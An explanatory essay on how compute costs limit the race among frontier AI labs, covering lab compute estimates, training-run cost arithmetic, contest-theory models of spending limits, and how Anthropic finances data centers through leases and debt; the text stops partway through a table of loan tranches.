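# Compute costs as a limit on the race to AGI

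## What the race to AGI is and what a place in it costs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave the most familiar definition in its 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". There is no agreed test for whether a system qualifies, and some companies now prefer the term superintelligence, meaning systems well beyond human ability. The race to AGI is the competition among several companies to be the first to reach AGI or superintelligence.

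The competitors are the frontier labs, the developers whose best models are at or near the most capable in the world. Five of them stand out for the computing power they use, according to estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry. The table gives computing power in H100 equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

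| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025 (median estimate) | 90% range | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rents nearly all |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Mostly Google's own |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rents nearly all |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly Meta's own |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

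Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity that labs use to develop and run AI models, or the amount of calculation these perform. A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Researchers have found that prediction improves along a fairly smooth curve, called a scaling law, as they enlarge the model and feed it more data. Both take more compute, which is why labs want so much of it. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) notes that capability gains require exponential increases in computing power, so each further gain takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one.

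Scaling laws describe a model's average prediction error, but they do not determine which useful abilities it will have at a given size. Better algorithms can also raise capability without more chips. Even so, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes the scaling of compute as the key physical trend behind frontier progress. OpenAI has acted as if it were, increasing the power capacity of its data centers from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

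### The belief in a decisive prize

The prize is what a lab believes it would gain by reaching AGI first, whether money, power or influence over the outcome. In most industries the first company to market gains some advantage, but the second still does well enough. The usual argument that AGI would be different is that a system able to do the work of AI researchers could help build a better successor, which could in turn help build a better one. By this argument, a lab that began this process a few months ahead would widen its lead, and its rivals might never catch up.

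In the January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about competition between the United States and China. He argued that a temporary lead might turn into a lasting advantage because AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a podcast interview that September that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly and being out of position for superintelligence was the bigger risk. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried about a competitive race that left no time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first, which makes little sense unless it matters a great deal who gets there first.

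By late 2026 a form of the belief had reached investors. Anthropic published a prospectus for a share listing that October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the company's core business plan to be "closing the loop", which means having AI improve AI, and read the company as claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. This is one commentator's reading, and companies use prospectuses to list whatever might go wrong. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic went further in an amendment a week later, telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

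Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) they argued that no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects. They think the gains come from adoption, as firms and governments rebuild their work around a new technology, which is slow whoever invents it. A lead of a few months would then be worth little. Commercial results so far fit their view better. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026. A company with a decisive lead would have little need to cut prices. People who accept the premise can answer that the prize comes only after research is automated, so sales in 2026 have no bearing on it. Nobody can settle the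 matter yet, and meanwhile the race depends on what the people who control the budgets believe.

### How hard a lab is racing

Racing intensity, or how hard labs push to be first, can be measured by total spending, the pace of capability gains, or the share of resources that labs put into speed instead of safety. These three measures can move in different directions.

Spending is the easiest measure to observe and also the easiest to misread. Epoch AI noted that by May 2026 the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30% within the year. A lab could therefore spend much more without getting more compute. Total spending also includes the money a lab spends on answering customers' questions, which brings AGI closer only through the revenue it earns. The pace of gains can also rise without more spending if researchers find methods that need less compute.

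The balance between speed and safety is harder to measure, because labs seldom publish it and have to decide for themselves which work counts as safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes three things for the public to track: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab allocates its compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in the week of July 13 to 20 and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week at one company is thin evidence, and a compute share misses safety work that needs people more than chips. A lab that doubled its research compute and kept the safety share at 6% would be racing harder as measured by total compute,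 but no harder as measured by the balance between speed and safety, even though safety work would get twice as much compute as before.

### The price of a training run

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures come from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's, which started from a higher base, about threefold. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the $16 billion that press reports gave for 2025. OpenAI depends on outside money because its revenue does not yet cover its spending. In 2025 it spent $34 billion in total on revenue of $13 billion, according to Financial Times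 reporting relayed in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

The item in the bill that gets the most attention is the final training run, the single run that produces a released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used a simple formula for its cost:

cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

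Operations are the additions and multiplications in the run. As a rule of thumb, their number is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Chip speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second. Utilization is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches in practice. It is always well below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Dividing by 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

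Suppose a lab trains a model with a trillion parameters on 83 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, the run takes 5×10^26 operations. An H100-class chip has a peak speed of 9.89×10^14 operations a second. At 35% utilization it performs about 3.5×10^14 a second, or 1.25×10^18 an hour, so the run needs about 400 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $800 million. To finish within 100 days, the lab would need about 167,000 chips running continuously.

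The estimate depends on uncertain inputs. For ordinary training, Denain and Wu assumed a utilization of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. Across those ranges, the same run costs between $600 million and $2.8 billion. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, uses chips even less efficiently because the model spends much of the time generating its attempts. Labs have also moved to newer chips with different speeds and prices.

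In a much-cited forecast from a few years ago, Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They amortized the hardware, counting only the value that chips lost during the hours a run used them. They estimated that chips lose about 28% of their value in the first year as better ones appear. On this basis, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million in hardware and energy to train. Buying the hardware outright cost about $800 million, and a lab needed access to all of it before training could begin. If costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million, the most expensive run would pass $1 billion around the start of 2027. Amodei had expected the industry to come close to $1 billion for a single run as early as 2024.

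Labs rarely disclose what individual runs cost, so outsiders have to check the forecast against budgets. OpenAI spent around $500 million in 2024 on all the final runs behind its released models, by Epoch AI's estimate, which almost rules out a billion-dollar run there on Amodei's schedule. Its compute bill has grown enormously since. If research took half of the $50 billion bill in 2026, as it did in 2025, and final runs took a tenth of research spending, as in 2024, then final runs cost about $2.5 billion. Both assumptions are highly uncertain. Cottier and colleagues also found that estimates based on rental prices were, on average, about twice as high as those based on amortization. Halving the $2.5 billion to adjust for this leaves room for one billion-dollar run and little else. The forecast therefore looks about right, though no outsider can confirm it.

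### Why "the cost of a model" misleads

Cottier and colleagues also warned that only the best-funded organizations would be able to finance frontier models. They have been right so far, but mostly for reasons other than the billion-dollar training run.

OpenAI's 2024 accounts show that it spent about $5 billion that year on research compute, which covers developing models but not serving them to customers. Final training runs took $500 million, a tenth of the total. The rest went on scaling experiments, synthetic data (training material that models write), basic research, and trial versions and models that OpenAI never released. Denain and Wu found that final runs were also a minority of research compute spending at two much smaller Chinese developers. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues had assumed that total development compute was between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, but at OpenAI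 it was ten times, measured in dollars.

A lab whose model is reported to cost $800 million may spend $8 billion a year on research compute. Multiplying the reported figure by ten doesn't give the model's true cost, because a year of experiments contributes to several models, including some that don't exist yet, and any division of the cost among them is arbitrary. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so a final run that takes a tenth of the money does more than a tenth of the calculation. The famously low figure that the Chinese lab DeepSeek gave for its V3 model also misled people, because it left out the research that came before the final run.

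A lab finds out which ideas work by running experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes two inputs to this process: researchers (human or AI), who come up with ideas and write the code to test them, and research compute, which runs the tests. Neither is of much use without the other. Tadepalli takes one equation for this from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt: software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Software progress here means better algorithms, data and training methods that reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Under that equation, doubling research compute alone speeds up a lab's progress by about 37%. The exponents are a modeling choice, and Tadepalli's own argument does not depend on them. But if anything like this relation holds, a lab cannot reach the front by paying for one enormous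 training run. It has to fund experiments every year, at least as long as it has no leader to learn from.

### Customers and staff

Epoch AI pieced together a rough breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending from press reports, and calls it somewhat speculative. Of the $9.7 billion total, $4.1 billion went to research compute, $2.7 billion to serving customers, and $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. OpenAI's spending in the first quarter of 2026 leaned further toward research. The company spent $8.6 billion on research and development, a category that includes more than compute, and $3.5 billion on cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of running models for customers. The OpenAI figures come from The Information, as cited in a Chinese financial news report, 龙 (2026), *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*.

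Serving customers is the only part of the compute bill that directly pays for itself. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute of all kinds and took in $11.6 billion of revenue, a little over two dollars for each dollar of compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). But serving customers competes with research for capacity, because many of the same chips can do either job. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025; research had the larger share the year before.

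Staff cost more than outsiders tend to expect. Cottier and colleagues estimated that research staff, including their shares in the company, accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost of developing four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. Energy accounted for 2% to 6%. Pay has stayed high. OpenAI's share awards to employees alone exceeded $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than double the year before. Compute spending has grown faster at Anthropic, where it was slightly more than half of the $17.5 billion in operating expenses in the third quarter.

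### Building data centers or renting them

Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to operate. OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025 equaled that of about two such sites.

To compare this with rent, the purchase has to be converted into a yearly cost. Epoch AI charges 24 cents a year for each dollar of servers and networking and 13 cents for each dollar of building. These rates cover wear and the return the owner could have earned elsewhere, and the rate for servers is higher because they go out of date much sooner. With running costs added, the total is $8.5 million a year per megawatt, or $8.5 billion for the gigawatt. Electricity accounts for only about $0.6 billion of that on the model's assumptions. How long the equipment lasts matters far more. The yearly cost is about $13 billion if the chips are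 worth keeping for three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

Estimates of cost per gigawatt vary between sources, often only because some count the power used by the servers and others count the power supplied to the whole facility. In another estimate, Epoch AI put the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but nearer $30 billion per gigawatt for the whole facility, because cooling and other overheads use part of the supply. The $38 billion figure is per gigawatt of server power.

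Google and Meta can fund building on this scale from their own businesses, and they share the resulting chips between their AI labs and other work such as advertising and cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell AI products that compete with Anthropic's, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". Renting at short notice is also expensive. About half of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, $5.0 billion, went on short-term commitments, which the company said cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts and were a main cause of that quarter's $567 million operating loss.

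Anthropic's solution is to make longer commitments. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and manage the buildings, while Anthropic leases the compute for $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Rijo reported that by early November 2026, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases of all kinds had reached about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure and some of it stretching over two decades. A lab that rents this way avoids the $38 billion upfront cost but takes on years of fixed payments.

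## How a spending limit changes a race

A lab that believes in the prize wants to spend heavily, but it can only spend what someone is willing to pay. The argument that cost separates the motive to race from the means has four premises:

1. The more a lab believes in the prize, the more it wants to spend.
2. A lab's rank in the race depends on its compute.
3. Someone has to pay for that compute.
4. The people who pay need not share the lab's belief.

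Any of the four can fail, but if all of them hold, a lab may spend far less than its leaders would like, and stronger belief inside the lab will not make up the difference.

Lab leaders who believe in the prize may still not want to spend more. Amodei explained in February 2026 that data centers take one to two years to build and reserve, so Anthropic has to order them before it knows what it will earn (Fortune, 2026). Revenue growing tenfold a year from about $10 billion would reach $1 trillion in two years. But if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of compute and revenue came in at $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. A bankrupt lab can't win, so a bigger prize also gives a lab more to lose by overspending. Leaders who believe in the prize differ on how much of this risk to accept. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending*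 (2025), Amodei called the choice a "real dilemma" and suggested that some companies were taking on too much risk. Labs may also spend heavily without believing in a decisive prize, because customers pay for AI.

A lab's rank in the race need not closely follow how much compute it has. A lab with better methods, or one that copies a leader, may match its rivals with fewer chips. Payment for compute can also come late. Some of Anthropic's commitments run for two decades, and the race may be over before they end.

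The last premise fails where a believer controls the money. Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes, according to a Fortune headline that ran beside Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*. Other shareholders can sell their shares if they think Meta is spending too much, but they can't outvote him. OpenAI and Anthropic depend far more on persuading outsiders to fund them.

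### A contest between two labs

A simple model makes the argument exact. Two labs compete for a prize worth V. Lab 1 spends s1, lab 2 spends s2, and lab 1 wins with probability s1/(s1 + s2). Economists call this a lottery contest, because each dollar works like a raffle ticket. The loser doesn't get its money back, so lab 1's expected gain is

V × s1/(s1 + s2) − s1

One more dollar raises lab 1's chance of winning by s2/(s1 + s2)². The dollar is worth spending as long as V × s2/(s1 + s2)² is greater than 1, and the lab stops when it equals 1. Because the labs are alike, they spend the same amount, s. The condition then becomes V/(4s) = 1, so each lab spends V/4.

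With a prize of $400 billion, each lab wants to spend $100 billion. Their chances are even, as they would be if each had spent $1 billion, but a lab that cut back alone would lower its expected gain. If one lab dropped to $40 billion while its rival stayed at $100 billion, its chance of winning would fall to 29% and its expected gain would fall from $100 billion to $74 billion.

Now suppose that neither lab can raise more than $40 billion. Both spend all of it. The limit is a binding constraint, meaning that loosening it slightly would change what the labs do. A limit of $120 billion would not bind, because neither lab wants to spend that much. The shadow price of a binding limit is the net gain to a lab from one more dollar of budget. If B is the budget of each lab, the shadow price is

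V/(4B) − 1

If the prize is worth $400 billion and each lab has a $40 billion budget, spending one more dollar would add $2.50 to a lab's expected winnings, a net gain of $1.50.

If the labs come to believe the prize is worth $4 trillion, each would like to spend $1 trillion. Each still spends $40 billion, because that is all it has, but the shadow price rises to 24.

| Situation | Lab 1 spends | Lab 2 spends | Lab 1's chance of winning | Lab 1's shadow price |
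|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion prize, no limit | $100 billion | $100 billion | 50% | 0 |
| $400 billion prize, both labs limited to $40 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion | 50% | 1.5 |
| $4 trillion prize, both labs limited to $40 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion | 50% | 24 |
| $400 billion prize, only lab 1 limited, to $20 billion | $20 billion | $69 billion | 22% | 2.5 |

### Belief when the money has run out

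Once labs reach the spending limit, a stronger belief in the value of AGI can't raise their spending, but it makes them try harder to escape the limit. Suppose two labs are each limited to $40 billion, and one finds another $10 billion. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 56%. If the prize is $400 billion, that increase is worth about $22 billion, so the lab comes out $12 billion ahead. If the prize is $4 trillion, it comes out $212 billion ahead. A lab that expected the larger prize would go to great lengths to win over investors, find partners or get more from each chip. Someone who looked only at total spending would not notice this extra effort.

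If both labs find the extra money, the gain disappears, because their chances return to 50% and each has spent $10 billion more. Although each lab would pay to get out of the shared limit, both do better with it, with an expected gain of $160 billion each instead of $100 billion.

Investors may stop at $40 billion, even though the next dollar would bring $2.50 of expected winnings by the lab's estimate, because they value the prize less than the lab does. If they think it is worth $160 billion, the next dollar brings exactly one dollar of expected winnings, so they stop at $40 billion. The budget limit is then V/4, where V is the investors' estimate of the prize rather than the lab's. This makes the fourth premise precise, and it means that the limit can vanish quickly if investors raise their estimate.

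Investors may also hold back even if they agree about the value of the prize. *Cash Breeds Success* (Schroth and Szalay, 2010) models a patent race in which firms need outside money and investors can't check how hard a firm works. The investor takes a share of any winnings, so the firm has less reason to work hard. The more outside money the firm needs, the larger the share and the weaker the effort. Strong rivals make this worse by reducing the firm's chance of winning, which leads the investor to ask for a larger share, and beyond some point no deal is possible. In a race like this, one lab's spending can lower the amount another lab is able to spend.

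Schroth and Szalay tested the model on US drug patents awarded between 1975 and 1999. On average, a firm was more likely to win a patent if it held more cash, and less likely if its rivals held more. This held after they accounted for technological leadership and patenting experience, which makes it less likely that the cash was only a sign of a better research department. Drug companies were racing for well-defined patents, though, and a lab chasing AGI offers investors a much vaguer prize.

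### When only one lab is short of money

If lab 1 can spend only $20 billion and lab 2 has no limit, lab 2's best choice is given by

s2 = √(V × s1) − s1

For a $400 billion prize, lab 2 spends about $69 billion, well below the $100 billion it would spend against an equal. At that level it already has a 78% chance of winning, and spending more would add little to that chance. A limit on one lab's spending therefore reduces the other's as well, and total spending falls from $200 billion to $89 billion.

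*A note on contests with a constrained choice set of effort* (Klunover and Morgan, 2018) uses a more general version of this result. In a large family of two-player contests, a player's best effort is highest when it equals the rival's. It falls if the rival's effort rises or drops from that point, because a rival that spends far more discourages effort and one that spends far less can be beaten with little.

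A lab that has money still spends more if it believes the prize is larger. If lab 2 expects a $4 trillion prize and its rival can spend only $20 billion, lab 2 would spend $263 billion. That is less than four times what it would spend for a prize a tenth as large, because a weak rival gives it little reason to spend more.

With three labs, a spending limit on one can make the other two spend more. Without limits, three equal labs competing for $400 billion would spend $89 billion each. If one can afford only $20 billion, the other two raise their spending to $99 billion each, because each now faces one serious rival instead of two and an extra dollar improves its chances more. Total spending still falls, from $267 billion to $218 billion.

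Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found a similar dependence in a model where labs choose how much of their compute goes to research. If one of two labs voluntarily holds back, its rival slows down too. With three labs, the rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times the value that a lab keeps whether it wins or loses, and speed up if it is less. These results apply to small amounts of restraint by labs that start out level. The real race has five large labs, so money trouble at one of them may not slow the others.

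### When compute comes in large steps

In the contest model, labs can spend any amount, but a real lab can't buy a tenth of a useful data center. Klunover and Morgan found that when two equal players can choose only certain levels of effort, they settle on one of the two levels closest to what they would have chosen freely. A small change in the available levels can move them from one to the other.

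Suppose the prize is again $400 billion, and each lab can either keep its present program or move to one costing $150 billion. If the present program costs $40 billion, both labs move to the larger one. If it costs $60 billion, both keep it, because the larger program offers too small an advantage over a $60 billion rival to justify spending another $90 billion.

The same paper has a more extreme example, in which a lab must either spend nothing or pay a large minimum. In a contest for a $400 billion prize, both labs pay if the minimum is slightly below $200 billion, and neither does if it is slightly above. Rising costs could then end a race abruptly. But this result assumes that two labs that spend nothing each still have a 50% chance of winning, which is a poor assumption for AGI. If nobody gets AGI without paying for it, one lab will pay slightly more than $200 billion and the other will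 spend nothing.

### Races that take time

The contest also leaves out time. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, included it in one of the first mathematical models of a patent race, and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz published a similar model in 1980. In these models, as Vickers (1985) explains in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, each firm chooses its research effort at the start and pays for it all at once. More effort raises a firm's chance of making the discovery in any given month, but the date is random. A firm's chance of being first is its share of total effort, as in the contest. The expected wait until someone succeeds is one divided by total effort.

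A limit that halves every firm's effort doubles the average wait for AGI but does not change each firm's odds of winning. Suppose that two labs spending $100 billion each would take four years on average to reach AGI, and that effort is proportional to spending. If a limit held them to $40 billion each, they would take ten years. Research usually has diminishing returns, which shorten the delay. If effort grows only with the square root of spending, the wait would be a little over six years.

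How firms respond to a rival depends partly on when they pay for research. Vickers also describes a 1980 model by Tom Lee and Louis Wilde in which firms pay as they go and stop when someone wins. In that model, adding a rival makes each firm work faster, whereas in Loury's model, where firms commit their spending at the start, it makes each firm work less. Lee and Wilde's equations imply that a poor rival slows down all the others, however many there are. AI labs pay in both ways, since they sign contracts for years of compute and also rent chips at short notice. This makes it even harder to predict how they would respond to a rival in trouble.

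In all of these models, a firm that has searched for years is no closer to success than one that started yesterday. Vickers and Christopher Harris built a model in which past progress does count. Two players take turns moving toward a finish line, each step costs money, and there is no luck. Once one player is far enough ahead, the other gives up and the leader continues at its own pace. The lead required depends on how much each player values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it turns money into progress. The model doesn't include budgets, but a rival that clearly couldn't afford to finish would be no more of a threat than one that had fallen too far behind.

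A lab rarely knows how far it is from AGI, so a race model with uncertainty fits better. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the trailing player stays in the race. The leader works harder than the trailing player, and effort rises as the gap closes. A budget limit that keeps labs level could therefore make them compete harder with the money they have.

Experiments give this mixed support. Kassab and Xie (2025) had volunteers play patent races in a laboratory and found that they put in the most effort when tied, less when leading and the least when behind. But in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and a widening gap did not push the race toward monopoly.

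### How a limit can raise total spending

A budget limit lowers total spending in every version of the lottery contest above. But Che and Gale showed in *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998) that a limit can raise total spending in an all-pay auction, where every contestant pays and the highest spender wins for certain. They wrote about lobbying, but noted that limits on research spending might also raise the total and bring an innovation sooner.

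Suppose lab 1 values the prize at $400 billion and lab 2 values it at $200 billion. Lab 2 knows lab 1 will probably outspend it, so it often spends little or nothing. Lab 1 can therefore spend less too. Che and Gale's formula gives expected total spending of $150 billion, and lab 1 wins 75% of the time.

With a limit of $90 billion per lab, lab 2 can get an even chance at the prize by spending the maximum, because lab 1 can no longer outspend it. That chance is worth $100 billion to lab 2, so both labs spend $90 billion, and the total rises to $180 billion. A limit can also draw in labs that would otherwise stay out. A third lab that values the prize at $180 billion spends nothing without a limit, but with a limit of $55 billion, all three labs spend the maximum, for a total of $165 billion.

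With two labs, a spending limit raises expected total spending only if it is between $75 billion and $100 billion per lab. A higher limit leaves expected total spending unchanged, and a lower one reduces it. For example, if the limit were $40 billion per lab, the total would be $80 billion.

The effect also depends on the highest spender being certain to win. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, showed that it does not occur in a lottery contest, where each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. With the same two valuations, lab 1 would spend $89 billion and lab 2 would spend $44 billion in such a contest. A limit of $60 billion on each lab would lead lab 2 to increase its spending to about $50 billion, but lab 1 would have to cut its spending by more, so the total would fall from $133 billion to $110 billion.

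The effect of a spending limit depends heavily on how decisive a small lead is. In Gan's model, a lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55% of the time. But Gan chose that figure so that the labs in the model would put half of their compute into research, so it is not evidence about real races. Che and Gale's result is more worrying if a lead of a few months would be permanent, although even then the lab that spends most may not get ahead.

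Real budget limits are seldom absolute, since a lab can usually find more money on worse terms. Kaplan and Wettstein, in a comment on *Caps on Political Lobbying*, considered a limit that contestants can exceed at a cost. If that cost is the same for everyone, contestants spend as much in total as before, but part of the money goes on getting around the limit. For labs, this would mean less compute for the same money.

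*Caps on Political Lobbying: Reply* (Che and Gale, 2006) answers that such a limit can still raise total spending if it hurts the stronger contestant more than the weaker one. One of its examples is a contestant that is better at raising funds and relies on money, while its rival relies on other kinds of effort. A general shortage of capital might likewise hurt the AI lab that is best at raising funds more than a rival that depends on clever research.

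### Revenue, debt and a shared prize

In the contest model, labs can recover their spending only by winning the prize. If each dollar spent also brought in 50 cents from customers, the net cost of racing would halve, and each lab would want to spend $200 billion instead of $100 billion. The revenue would also raise the limit on what each lab could spend. Anthropic earned about two dollars per dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026, but that is an average, and an extra dollar of compute for experiments may earn nothing for years.

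Debt loosens the spending limit at first and tightens it later, when repayments fall due. Che and Gale (1997) pointed out in *Rent Dissipation When Rent Seekers Are Budget Constrained* that when contestants have to borrow, their total spending may understate the resources the contest uses up.

The assumption that the winner takes everything matters even more. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes the race to AGI as winner-take-all and shows that sharing the prize would weaken the motive to be first. In the contest, spending depends on the difference between what the winner and the loser receive. If the loser receives a quarter of a $400 billion prize, that difference is $200 billion, and each lab wants to spend $50 billion. With budgets of $40 billion, the shadow price falls from 1.5 to 0.25. If the loser receives 30%, each lab wants to spend exactly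 $40 billion, and the limit no longer binds.

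## How belief in the prize is turned into computing power

In the contest model, investors set a single spending limit based on what they think the prize is worth. A real lab pays for compute with money from customers, shareholders, landlords, lenders and suppliers, and most of them don't need an opinion about AGI. Someone who lends money for chips only has to believe that the lab will keep paying rent on them. A lab can therefore spend far more than it could raise from people who share its beliefs.

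| Source of money | Who has to agree | What they have to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Customers | The product is worth its price today |
| New shares | Investors | The company will be worth more than they paid |
| Parent company's cash | Whoever controls the parent | The lab is the best use of the money |
| Long leases | The lab's leaders and its landlords | Future revenue will cover the rent |
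| Debt secured on the leases | Banks, insurers and funds | The rent, or a sale of the equipment, will repay the loan |
| Supplier guarantees | Chip and cloud companies | The extra sales justify the risk |

### Revenue, shares and parent companies

Revenue is the funding source with the fewest conditions. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, or 55% of its $16.3 billion in revenue (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). In 2025, the same expense was 160% of revenue. But a lab has to reserve a data center a year or two before it earns anything, so relying on revenue alone would always limit the lab's purchases to what earlier demand could fund.

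Selling shares fills some of the gap. Shareholders own part of whatever the company becomes, so they are the outsiders who care most about the size of the prize. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Ignoring the delay before any payoff, that is about what an investor would pay for a certain $1 trillion business, or for a 10% chance of a $10 trillion business and a 90% chance of nothing. The price alone therefore can't show whether shareholders believe in AGI or just in a very good software company.

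Google and Meta can skip most of these steps. In a post quoted by Reece (2025), Zuckerberg promised hundreds of billions of dollars for compute to build superintelligence and wrote, "We have the capital from our business to do this." Only the people who control the parent company have to believe in such a plan, and at Meta that means Zuckerberg. But Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to cover the difference.

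Governments could also pay for computing power, and they might do so because they expect a national advantage rather than a profit. In 2025, Epoch AI mentioned an "AI Manhattan Project" as a way to speed up construction.

### Leases that other people can borrow against

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier. According to the prospectus, its strategy is to reserve buildings early and commit to the more expensive chips later. It orders compute 12 to 18 months before it needs it.

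When a lab signs a lease for a data center that hasn't been built, the developer can use the lease to borrow the cost of construction from a bank, because the rent can repay the loan. Global Data Center Hub compares this to a store chain signing a lease in a mall before the mall is built. The loan appears on the developer's books, and the lab doesn't have to spend its own cash on construction.

In exchange, the lab gives up flexibility. Some of Anthropic's agreements for power and data centers run for 20 years, with rents that rise every year. They include take-or-pay terms, which means Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the compute, and they pass fuel costs on to Anthropic without a cap. Its leases on chips from Broadcom, a chip designer, run for only five years, so a 20-year power contract will outlast several generations of chips. The developer of a gas plant for such a site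 has to believe that Anthropic will still be paying in the 2040s.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has committed to pay on its leases. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half came from businesses paying for what they use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, about 3% of the value of the leases it had signed but not started. It has been offering discounts to customers who agree to fixed minimum spending over several years, which would commit more of its income in advance, as its lease payments are.

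### How Anthropic financed $50 billion of compute

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines the financing of one large project. In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American compute infrastructure. Its annualized revenue (its current rate projected over a year) was then below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan, $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for buildings, none of which Anthropic borrowed directly.

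AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal, borrows money to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the debt. If the rent stops, the lenders have a claim on the chips. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo lead the lenders, alongside Blackstone and several global banks. They release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the debt stays roughly in line with the equipment that secures it.

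The lenders fall into three groups, called tranches.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

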